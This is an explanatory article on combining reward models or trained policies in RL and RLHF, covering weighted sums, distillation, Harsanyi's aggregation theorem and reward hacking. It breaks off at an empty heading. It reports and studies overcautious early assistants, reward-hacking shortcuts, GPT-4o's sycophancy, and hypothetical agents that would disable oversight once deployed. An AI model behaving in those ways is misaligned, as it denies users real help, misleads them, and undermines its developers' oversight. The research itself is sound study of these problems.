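# Combining several reward models or policies in one agent: conflict and predictability

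## Ways of combining rewards and policies, and what a goal is

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts) receives a number, called the *reward*, after it acts, and a training procedure changes the agent so that it collects higher rewards in future. Researchers developed the method for games and for controlling machines, and since 2019 they have also used it to train language models, the systems behind chat assistants.

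Few useful agents have only one reward. A chat assistant should give correct answers, follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and not flatter people, and its developers often have a separate score, or even a separately trained model, for each of these. When they combine them, the resulting agent sometimes behaves in ways that nobody would have expected from the parts. How well can one predict the combined agent's behaviour from its parts, and does it end up with several competing goals or one settled compromise? These questions are hard to answer partly because people use "reward", "goal" and especially "conflict" loosely.

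### One assistant, two scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat. The thermostat gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. By trial and error, it learns a rule such as "heater on below 70, off otherwise". The rule an agent uses to choose its actions is called a *policy*. In a language model, the policy is a large neural network and the action is a reply. Given a prompt, the network assigns probabilities to possible replies and produces one according to those probabilities.

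A thermometer can supply the thermostat's reward. No instrument measures whether a reply is good, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to stand in for human judgement. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model learns to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts the pick. In the usual version, which goes back to Bradley and Terry, replies A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ give

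$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A gap of 1 means people should pick A about 73 per cent of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected such comparisons at Anthropic for two qualities. For helpfulness, workers asked the assistant for ordinary help and chose the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke it into saying something bad and marked the *more harmful* reply. The two qualities can conflict. In an example from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a user asks how to become a serial killer. A full, well-organized answer is more helpful, but a refusal that mentions the legal risks is less harmful. Suppose the helpfulness model scores the answer 2 and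 the refusal −1, and the harmlessness model scores them −3 and 2.

Training starts from a language model that already writes well, the *reference model*, and developers usually charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. Bai and colleagues wrote the total reward as

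$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score. To find $D_{\text{KL}}$, take the replies that the new policy produces, ask how much likelier each has become than it was under the reference model, and average the logarithms. If the reference model answers the serial-killer question nine times in ten and the trained policy refuses nine times in ten, the result is $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9$, or about 1.76. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the price. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001. Since $D_{\text{KL}}$ typically stayed below 100, the charge stayed below 0.1, and they suspected that they could have done without it.

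The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without a penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of replies that score well only because of those mistakes. This is a form of *reward hacking*, scoring highly in a way the designers did not intend. Bai and colleagues observed something like it during training. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two. The two models' scores agreed on the policy's progress up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used to train the policy gave it higher scores than the other model did.

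### Where the combining happens

The most direct way to combine helpfulness and harmlessness is to merge their rewards into one before training the policy. A *weighted sum* multiplies each reward by a fixed number and adds the results. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) writes it for any number of objectives as $r^w=\sum_i w_i r_i$. With equal weights, the full answer in the example scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the refusal scores −1 + 2 = 1, so training favours refusing. If the weight on helpfulness is tripled, the answer scores 6 − 3 = 3 and the refusal scores −3 + 2 = −1, so training favours answering. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses "reward composition" more broadly for building one reward from several components.

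The weights can change during training. Dai and colleagues maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. They weighted the harm term with a multiplier, which they kept updating according to how harmful the model's replies currently were. Bai and colleagues combined the objectives even earlier, by training a single reward model on both sets of comparisons.

*Layering* adds a second reward to an agent that a first reward has already shaped. *Constitutional AI* (2022) started with assistants trained from human feedback for helpfulness alone and aimed to make them harmless as well. A second reward can also guide the agent's output while it runs, without changing its parameters. The network generates several continuations, a reward model scores them, and the best one goes into the reply. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) does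 this at sentence and paragraph boundaries, with scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) favors this approach because safety requirements and regulations keep changing, and replacing an outside reward signal is easier than retraining a model.

A developer can instead train one policy per reward and combine the finished policies. If each policy has a value function, which estimates the future reward after a given action, the developer can add the estimates and choose actions by the total. Another option is to combine output probabilities. For example, multiplying the probability that the helpful policy gives a reply by the probability that the harmless policy gives it yields a *product of policies*. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* uses a related method for diffusion models, which generate outputs by removing noise in steps.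 It combines the distributions of all the single-objective models at each step, without further training. The remaining option, *weight merging*, is to combine the policies' parameters. *MAVIS* (2025) describes Rewarded Soups, a method that trains one language model per objective and merges their parameters in proportion to a person's priorities.

The newest method trains one student model on several teachers. Lambert credits Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) with the first documented use of its modern form, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer first trains a set of specialists, usually from a common starting model. The student then writes its own reply to a prompt, and a label on the prompt selects one specialist. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in the reply, the specialist supplies the probabilities it would have assigned at that point, and training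 moves the student's probabilities towards them. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. Many of them cover skills such as mathematics or coding, but specialists can also cover safety. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) combines twelve specialists into one model, including one for safety and one for human preference. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines two, an expert in carrying out tasks and an "alignment expert" for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

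*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this method from pooling rewards and from merging parameters. With one teacher per reply, the rewards of 2 and −3 for the serial-killer question are never added together. What the student learns about that question depends on which teacher the prompt went to.

### Three things called conflict

Two rewards have a *ranking conflict* when they rank the same replies in opposite orders, as in the serial-killer case. Bai and colleagues found that reward models they trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. If the two qualities were unrelated, the models would have scored at about chance, so the qualities must often have ranked replies in opposite orders on these comparisons. The comparisons were not a random sample of conversation, though, since half the project consisted of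 provoking the assistant.

An *update conflict* occurs when two rewards imply changes to the network's parameters that partly cancel. This can happen without any ranking conflict, because a reward for working code and a reward for correct proofs may never score the same reply. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) cites potentially competing updates as a reason for training its specialists in code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following separately. Direct evidence of update conflicts is less common than claims about them. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw effect", where improvement in one domain degrades another, but attributes this mainly to damage from averaging parameters and to mismatched training data.

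A *goal conflict* occurs within the finished agent when two of its goals favour different actions in the same situation. A goal is what an agent's behaviour tends to bring about across situations, including ones that did not occur in training.

Ranking conflict can occur without goal conflict. For example, the thermostat could have a second reward that deducts a little for every minute the heater runs. At 66°F, the comfort reward ranks switching on higher, while the fuel reward ranks staying off higher. A thermostat trained on the sum of the two may learn the rule "heater on below 68". This rule has only one threshold, and the thermostat applies it without weighing warmth against fuel, because training already settled that tradeoff when it set the threshold at 68.

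Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons could favour help where it was appropriate and polite refusal where it was not. A policy trained on that reward might follow one rule about which requests to refuse, or it might have two goals that happen to balance on the training prompts. Its training record could look the same in either case.

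### Why a reward is not yet a goal

An assistant that has learned to refuse the serial-killer question might tend to prevent harm, to produce whatever a judge would score highly, or to refuse any prompt that mentions killing. On a narrow enough set of training prompts, all three tendencies earn identical rewards. They lead to different replies when a nurse asks which dose of a drug would kill a patient, or when the judge would fail to recognise that a reply is harmful.

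Bai and colleagues ran into a mild version of this. Many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Workers on the harmlessness task had only marked the worse reply, so the data showed what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request. Although nobody had asked for blanket caution, it scored well and was easy to learn.

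*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines several kinds of agent that behave identically in training. One wants reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake. Another wants long-run power and does what training rewards so that it will be deployed. A third is a "kludge", a bundle of separate drives, such as pleasing the user and passing the tests, that happen to add up to high reward. All of them would hack the reward given the chance. Once deployed, the power-seeker might try to disable oversight, whereas the kludge would be unlikely to pursue a very novel strategy competently. The post offers an argument rather than an experiment, and it concedes that its model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives. Still, the argument requires only that one training record be compatible with several goals. The kludge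 is the closest of these to an agent with several goals at once, and its drives need not match the rewards used in training one for one.

### What it would mean to predict a combination

The easiest forecast is of *average scores*, meaning how helpful and how harmless the combined agent will be on typical prompts. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of $D_{\text{KL}}$, so one can roughly estimate how far a policy must move to reach a given score. Results are mixed for agents built from already trained models. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* reports that the student matches or beats its best teacher in most domains, but *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) finds that students can struggle to recover some of their teachers' abilities when the teachers had different training procedures. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that new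 teachers can erode what the student already knew, and that the gains from weight merging are less reliable on large language models.

Forecasting *trade-offs* means predicting how much harmlessness an agent loses for each extra unit of helpfulness as the weights change. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* reports that steering a running model produces controlled and predictable shifts of this kind. *Swiss-Knife* points out, however, that when developers combine independently trained reward models, the one whose scores vary most dominates, whatever its official weight. In the serial-killer example, a helpfulness model with scores spread three times as wide would score the answer 6 and the refusal −3. The answer would then win at equal weights, because tripling the spread has the same effect as tripling the weight.

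Predicting *behaviour in new situations* requires more than predicting scores, because that behaviour depends on the agent's goals, which the scores do not determine. *Rare failures* are even harder to predict. A policy that gives a murderer useful advice once in ten thousand conversations has practically the same average score as one that never does. Success at one level of prediction also does not guarantee success at the next. For example, both scores could match their forecasts in an agent with *misalignment by composition*, which is unwanted behaviour that appears when training optimises two rewards together, although optimising either one alone gives acceptable behaviour.

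### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorems give certainty about idealised training. One in *From Approximation to Emergence* states that KL-penalised training tilts the reference model towards high-reward replies. A reply with zero probability under the reference model therefore still has zero probability after training. But real networks give almost no reply a probability of exactly zero, and real training samples a limited number of replies and may stop well short of the theorem's optimum.

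A small controlled world, such as a simple game, is the best place to establish cause, because the experimenter knows the true reward, can often inspect every state, and can train the same agent with and without the second reward as many times as needed. The result may not transfer to other systems, since size alone can change it. Bai and colleagues trained language models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that feedback training lowered the small models' scores on standard tests but maintained or raised those of the two largest. They warned against naive extrapolation from small models, a warning that applies even more to a gridworld. Experiments on language models come closer to the systems people use, but controlled comparisons are expensive at that scale, and academic groups often work with modest models, such as the 7-billion-parameter model Dai and colleagues used.

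Developers' reports describe deployed systems with real users, but they usually omit the comparison runs that would separate one cause from another. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave only an "early assessment" that changes which had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the flattery.

Apart from the theorems, all of this evidence concerns scores and behaviour. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations*, a LessWrong post, warns that a model could do better on such tests while its underlying motives stay the same. Studies of a network's internals could in principle distinguish an agent with one compromise goal from an agent with two separate goals. A researcher might look for one pattern of activity that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harm, then suppress each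 in turn and observe how the agent's behaviour changes. Finding the patterns would show only that the network represents helpfulness and harm, which a system with a single rule for refusing might also do. Suppressing them would be more informative, but only about the situations in which the researcher tries it.

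## What follows mathematically from adding two rewards

### The case for no surprises

A weighted sum of two rewards is itself a reward, with one number for every outcome. An ideal optimiser of the sum is therefore as consistent as an ideal optimiser of either part. It ranks all its options on one scale, so it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it has no separate second objective. A policy's average score on the sum is the weighted sum of its average scores on the parts. For example, a policy that averages 6 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness averages 4 when each reward has a weight of one half, however its scores vary across prompts.

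Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, went further and gave conditions under which adding is the only option. He wanted to combine the interests of different people. He assumed that each person's ranking of gambles, and the overall ranking made on everybody's behalf, follow expected utility theory, which assigns every outcome a number and ranks gambles by their average number. He also assumed the Pareto principle: a gamble that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that the overall number for an outcome is a weighted sum of the individual numbers.

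Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one gamble, a coin flip decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, it decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Each person has an even chance of the fruit they like in both gambles, so by the Pareto principle the gambles are equally good. If two coconuts count as zero, half the value of pleasing both equals half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob. Doubling both sides shows that the value of pleasing both is the sum of the values of pleasing each alone. Ann's weight in this sum is the overall value of moving her from a coconut to an apple while Bob has a coconut.

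If we replace Ann with the helpfulness reward and Bob with the harmlessness reward, a developer who accepts the same assumptions has to rank policies by a weighted sum of the two. The assumptions don't have to hold exactly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that if the overall ranking violates the Pareto conditions by no more than a small amount, its utility function stays within half that amount of a weighted sum. Mongin (1994) uses a weaker condition that applies only when everyone is indifferent between two gambles. This still forces a weighted sum plus a constant, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights are positive.

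The coin toss is also open to objection. One gamble pleases both people half the time, while the other always pleases exactly one of them. A developer could reasonably care about this difference, since an assistant that is both helpful and harmless in half its conversations is quite different from one that is always exactly one of the two. Under the Pareto principle, applied to gambles, this difference cannot matter. A weighted sum of average scores doesn't capture it either, which causes some of the surprises below.

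### Three policies and one weight

We can know how every policy would score without knowing which one training will produce. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies. The first earns 10 on reward 1 and 0 on reward 2, the second earns 0 and 10, and the third earns 4 on both. If reward 1 has weight $w$ and reward 2 has weight $1-w$, the policies' weighted totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4.

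| Policy | Total at w = 0.05 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| (0, 10) | 9.5 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (9, 9), in place of (4, 4) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

One of the extremes always totals at least 5, so no weight selects (4, 4). A developer who starts at $w=0.3$ and gradually raises the weight sees no change until 0.5, where the behaviour jumps from one extreme to the other. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) uses a similar case in a simulated kitchen. One reward gives 3 for cake and nothing for avocado toast, and the other gives 3 for toast and nothing for cake. Both give 1 for pasta, so no weighting of the two makes pasta the best dish.

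At a weight of exactly 0.5, the extremes tie, and so does any random mixture of them. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each run and then follows one extreme averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both rewards. A test that reports only average scores would make this agent look balanced, even though it follows one extreme or the other in every run. The agent has to toss the coin once before the run, not at every step. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the example of a hallway, where choosing at random between "always go left" and "always go right" takes the agent to one end, but choosing left or right afresh at every step makes it wander back and forth.

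The KL penalty softens the jump. With a penalty coefficient of $\lambda$, ideal training multiplies the reference model's odds between two replies by $e^{\text{gap}/\lambda}$, where the gap is the difference between their total rewards. At $w=0.51$ the gap between the extremes is 0.2. If the reference model gave them equal odds, a coefficient of 1 produces a policy that favors the first by about 55 to 45. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, the policy is practically certain to choose the first over the second.

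If the third policy's scores rise to (9, 9), its weighted total is 9 at every weight, so it wins at all weights between 0.1 and 0.9, although training on either reward alone would not select it. In general, a policy earning $(c, c)$ wins at weights between $1-c/10$ and $c/10$, provided $c$ is above 5. A policy that earns 4.9 on both rewards never wins, but if further training improves it to 5.1, it wins at equal weights. A slight gain in ability can therefore change the behaviour completely, even if the rewards and weights stay the same.

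Whether the third policy is desirable depends on what it does. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant that books a flight for Alice, choosing among a $1 flight of nine hours, a $2 flight of five hours, a $6 flight of two hours and a $9 flight of one hour. One reward subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour, so the $9 flight scores highest. The other subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour, so the $1 flight scores highest. When the two are added with equal weights, the $2 flight scores highest, with a total of −70, against −80 for the $6 flight and −100 for each of the others. It is a sensible compromise, though neither reward alone selects it. If the weights sum to 1, raising the weight on the first reward shifts the choice to the next faster flight at about 0.13, 0.59 and 0.81.

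But the (9, 9) policy could just as well be an unintended shortcut. For example, it might answer a dangerous question with a long reply that sounds thorough and cautious but contains nothing usable. The helpfulness model gives this reply 9 for its length and detail, and the harmlessness model gives it 9 for its warnings. A developer who trains on each reward separately would see real answers from the helpfulness reward and plain refusals from the harmlessness reward, but never the shortcut. This is a minimal example of misalignment by composition. The shortcut ranks second on each reward, so checking the runners-up would reveal it here, but a language model has far too many possible policies for anyone to do that.

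### What a weight of 0.5 means

A weight has meaning only relative to the units of the reward it multiplies. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so one can build the weights into the scales and add the utilities directly. This also means that a choice of units can introduce weights unnoticed. If reward 1 is expressed in units a tenth the size, the policies earn (100, 0), (0, 10) and (90, 9). At equal weights the first extreme now beats the compromise by 50 to 49.5, although nothing about the agent or its options has changed. The developer would have to give reward 1 a weight of about 0.09 to restore the old balance. d’Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, observe that the theorem is generally presented for a "single profile", one fixed set of utility functions, so it doesn't supply weights that still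 apply after one of those functions is rescaled.

Learned reward models rarely have comparable units, so the model whose scores vary most can dominate the sum, as *Swiss-Knife* warned. If two models' scores are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 1, their equally weighted sum has a correlation of 0.95 with the first model's scores and only 0.32 with the second's, so training on the sum is, for most purposes, the same as training on the first model alone.

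Dividing each reward by its standard deviation helps, but only for the replies on which the developer measured that deviation. A reward's influence depends on how much its scores differ among the replies the policy is choosing between. A harmlessness model's scores may vary widely across all prompts but be identical for every answer about cooking, in which case the model has no influence on the choice among those answers. The balance can also shift during training. Once the policy stops producing harmful replies, its replies all get similar harmlessness scores, so helpfulness decides almost every comparison even though the weights haven't changed.

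### Second rewards that leave the best policy alone

One class of second reward is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. *Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise wait a long time for its first success. These extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again and again.

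Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to the form of the added reward. Their remedy is to assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and to reward each move from $s$ to a new state $s'$ by the change in potential:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent's total return shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Add up these extra rewards along a run of $T$ steps, discounting each one, and nearly everything cancels:

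$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term on the right shrinks towards zero over a long run if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. For runs that end, the designer can set the potential of the final state to zero. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total from that state changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. For the bicycle, the potential might be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, moving a metre closer to the goal adds 1, moving a metre away subtracts 1, and riding in a loop adds nothing overall.

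No other form of added reward has such a general guarantee. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition may make a worse policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to all changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, however, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards that lack this guarantee.

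Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged because the second reward cancels out when policies are compared. A penalty for harm that cancelled out in this way would leave the best policy exactly as harmful as before. Shaping can help an agent learn the policy that is best under the first reward, but a developer who wants a second reward to change the final behaviour has to give up the guarantee.

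### Preferences that no weights can express

Some ways of combining two objectives are not weighted sums. Dai and colleagues, for instance, maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. Whether a single reward could do the same job is part of an older debate about the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's proposal that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly what conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

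A goal can be modeled as a ranking of gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The ranking must cover every pair of gambles (completeness) and contain no cycles (transitivity). If A ranks above B, then a coin toss between A and C must rank above the same toss between B and C (independence). If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). The fifth axiom is that putting the same experience before two possible futures must multiply the difference in value between them by a discount factor, which may depend on the experience but not on the futures. A ranking corresponds to a reward computed from the latest experience alone if and only if it satisfies all five axioms.

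A limit on average harm violates independence, because mixing two policies with the same third policy can reverse their ranking. Suppose each policy has two scores, its helpfulness and its margin below the limit, which is negative when the policy does too much harm. Giving cautious hints earns (1, 0), answering everything earns (10, −1), and refusing everything earns (0, 1). Hints rank above answering everything because answering everything exceeds the limit. Mixing each half and half with refusing everything gives averages of (0.5, 0.5) for hints and (5, 0) for answers. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with answers now ranks higher because it is more helpful. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

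A fixed weight can't reproduce this choice. If one adds $\lambda$ times the margin to the helpfulness score, answering everything totals $10-\lambda$ and refusing everything totals $\lambda$. Below $\lambda=5$, the agent gets the highest total by answering everything, which exceeds the limit. Above 5, it gets the highest total by refusing everything. At 5, both options and every mixture of them tie, so the agent has no reason to choose the half-and-half mixture that the developer wanted. An adjustable multiplier, such as the one Dai and colleagues used, can stay close to 5. Even then, the agent answers everything in half of the mixture's runs, so the limit holds only on average and not in each conversation.

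Strict priorities break continuity instead. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. If safety came strictly first, no saving of time could make up for even the smallest increase in the chance of a crash, so there would be no break-even point. A taxi that followed this rule would accept an hour's delay to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, and few passengers would want to ride in it. The axioms were proposed as conditions of rational preference, and someone who accepts them can argue that the mistake lies in strict priorities rather than in the inability of rewards to express them.

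Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found a similar limit in reinforcement learning. They considered rules that rank policies by their average totals on several rewards, and asked when a single *Markovian* reward, one that depends only on the current state and action, gives the same ranking. In a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem, they showed that if any such reward works, so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. The extension isn't trivial, because their theorem allows infinitely many possible runs and considers only the gambles that some policy can produce. Apart from degenerate cases, no Markovian reward can reproduce strict priorities, maximising the lower of two averages, counting how many targets a policy meets, or maximising one reward subject to a floor on another. When the goal is to maximise the lower average, the right action can depend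 on the past. An agent that has collected plenty of reward 1 should go after reward 2, but a Markovian reward doesn't depend on what the agent has already collected.

The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. For any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markovian reward makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate use the stricter test because training seldom reaches the optimum, so the reward must also rank mediocre policies correctly. They add that specialised algorithms can pursue many of these goals directly.

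Someone cautious may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, but an optimiser picks the second because it averages 5.5. In the same paper, Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can prevent this by making large totals count for less across all possible runs. The exception is environments whose possible paths branch and never rejoin, such as writing a reply when the state is the whole text so far. A developer can therefore score each finished reply by the *smaller* of its two rewards. In the example with three policies, if every run earns the listed scores, that reward gives 4 to the compromise and 0 to both extremes. A coin toss between the extremes also averages 0. So the problem with (4, 4) comes from adding the rewards, and other ways of reducing them to one number can avoid it.

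### When raising one reward lowers another

While formalising reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues examined whether two sensible but different rewards can always avoid conflict. They call two rewards *hackable* if there is some pair of policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. Usually one reward is a proxy, which training increases, and the other is what the designer really wants, but the definition is symmetric, so it covers any two rewards that a developer might combine.

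Their main theorem is that, if the agent may choose any policy, including random ones, two rewards avoid being hackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Suppose that both rewards vary between policies and that no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. Some policy is then best on both rewards and another is worst on both. The agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which of the two to follow, and changing the coin's weight produces a scale from worst to best on each reward. Now suppose that some other policy matches the 60 per cent point of the scale on reward 1 but the 40 per cent point on reward 2. Switching from it to the policy with a fair coin would lower reward 1 and raise reward 2, which contradicts the assumption. So every policy must sit at the same point on both scales, which means that the rewards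 rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues extended the result to policies that can't remember an initial coin toss, and showed that it still holds if the agent is restricted to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones.

Their cleaning robot example shows that whether two rewards disagree can depend on whether the robot may act randomly. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but rewards only the attic and bedroom. If the robot must pick a definite set of rooms, this reward never disagrees with the owner's values. Rewarding only the attic does cause a disagreement, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more. If the robot can act randomly, even rewarding both the attic and bedroom causes a disagreement. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen with probability 0.9 earns an expected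 reward of 0.9, less than the 1 for cleaning the attic, but is worth 1.8 to the owner. When the list of policies is finite, however, there is always some pair of rewards that differ in a non-trivial way but never disagree.

For almost any two rewards worth combining, training can therefore raise the total while lowering one of its parts. The theorem doesn't show that this will happen, or how often. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict", since one pair of policies is enough to violate it, even if training would never find either of them. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward undervalues that policy.

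*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to practice. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

Under this definition, a sum can be hackable even if neither of its parts is. For example, suppose the three policies described earlier are three kinds of reply, with a true value of 6 for each extreme and −5 for the (9, 9) shortcut. Suppose also that the reference model gives each extreme a quarter of the time and a dull reply, which scores zero on everything, half the time. It gives the shortcut so rarely that it barely affects the averages. The model's average true value is then about 3, and both rewards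 and their sum correlate positively with the true value. Optimising either reward alone raises the true value from about 3 to 6, but optimising their equally weighted sum lowers it to −5. Data from the reference model would contain almost no sign of this, because the shortcut hardly ever appears in them.

### When two sources of reward contradict each other

The two rewards can also be estimates of the same thing, what somebody wants, as in the case Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied. Alice says she wants healthy avocado toast, but she almost always eats cake. A method that learns from what she says confidently infers that she prefers toast, while a method that learns from her choices confidently infers that she prefers cake. At least one of these inferences is wrong. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness.

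The standard way to combine two independent pieces of evidence is to multiply the probability of the first by the probability of the second for each possible preference, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This works if both methods rest on a correct account of how Alice's words and choices reflect her wishes. Suppose they don't and, with no prior leaning, the first method on its own gives toast 94.9 per cent, pasta 5 per cent and cake 0.1 per cent, while the second gives the same figures with toast and cake swapped. The products are 0.00095 for toast, 0.00095 for cake and 0.0025 for pasta. After rescaling, pasta has a probability of 57 per cent, although each method gave it only 5 per cent. The tiny products were a sign that something had gone wrong, but rescaling hides how small they were. A product of policies multiplies probabilities in the same way.

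Assuming that each estimate equals the truth plus bell-curve noise doesn't solve the problem. In the version that Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested, the combined estimate centres on the average of the two rewards, and its spread doesn't depend on how much they differ. The agent is therefore as confident when the sources contradict each other as when they nearly agree.

Their alternative, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design*, combines behaviours instead of reward numbers. It first works out how an agent would act under each of the two rewards, then mixes simulated runs of both behaviours in a random proportion. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, then finds one reward that explains the whole mix. Repeating this with other proportions gives a range of candidate rewards. The agent can treat that range as its uncertainty about what Alice wants, ask her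 questions, and avoid steps that would close off an option.

Each candidate reward leads to behaviour whose average features, such as the number of cakes baked or the dollars spent, lie between those of the two original agents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used this to prove that following any candidate does at least as well, measured by the true reward, as following the worse of the two original rewards. Simply adding the rewards gives no such guarantee, as the (9, 9) shortcut showed. If both original rewards are badly wrong, the guarantee offers little protection.

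The method can also exclude good compromises. For Alice's flights, the behaviours in between are mixtures of the $1 flight and the $9 flight, which leaves out the five-hour $2 flight that the sum selected. Similarly, in the simulated kitchen, the agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. Because the original rewards led to cake or toast, the method supported making dough, which used up the flour and ruled out pasta. This is efficient if Alice wants cake or toast, but it is a mistake if each source was partly wrong and she wanted pasta.

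A variant of the method also considers rewards that take one feature's value from the first source and another's from the second. With this variant the agent preserved the flour, but when the sources agree on only part of the behaviour, the agent is no longer guaranteed to do that part. Both versions were less prone than the other methods to let a strong toast reward override a weaker cake reward, though they occasionally left the agent doing nothing. The experiments used a toy kitchen whose rules the agent knew completely. In a realistic environment, every candidate reward would require its own round of inverse reinforcement learning, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn could take a prohibitive amount of computation.

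## What follows mathematically from combining finished policies

A developer who trains an agent on a sum of rewards must retrain it whenever the sum changes. A developer who already has one trained agent per reward may prefer to combine the agents, either by adding their estimates of how good each action is or by multiplying the probabilities they give it. Under certain conditions, both methods produce exactly the agent that ideal training on the summed reward would produce. Otherwise, the combined agent can do things that none of the original agents would do alone, such as standing still for ever between two prizes.

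### Adding up action values

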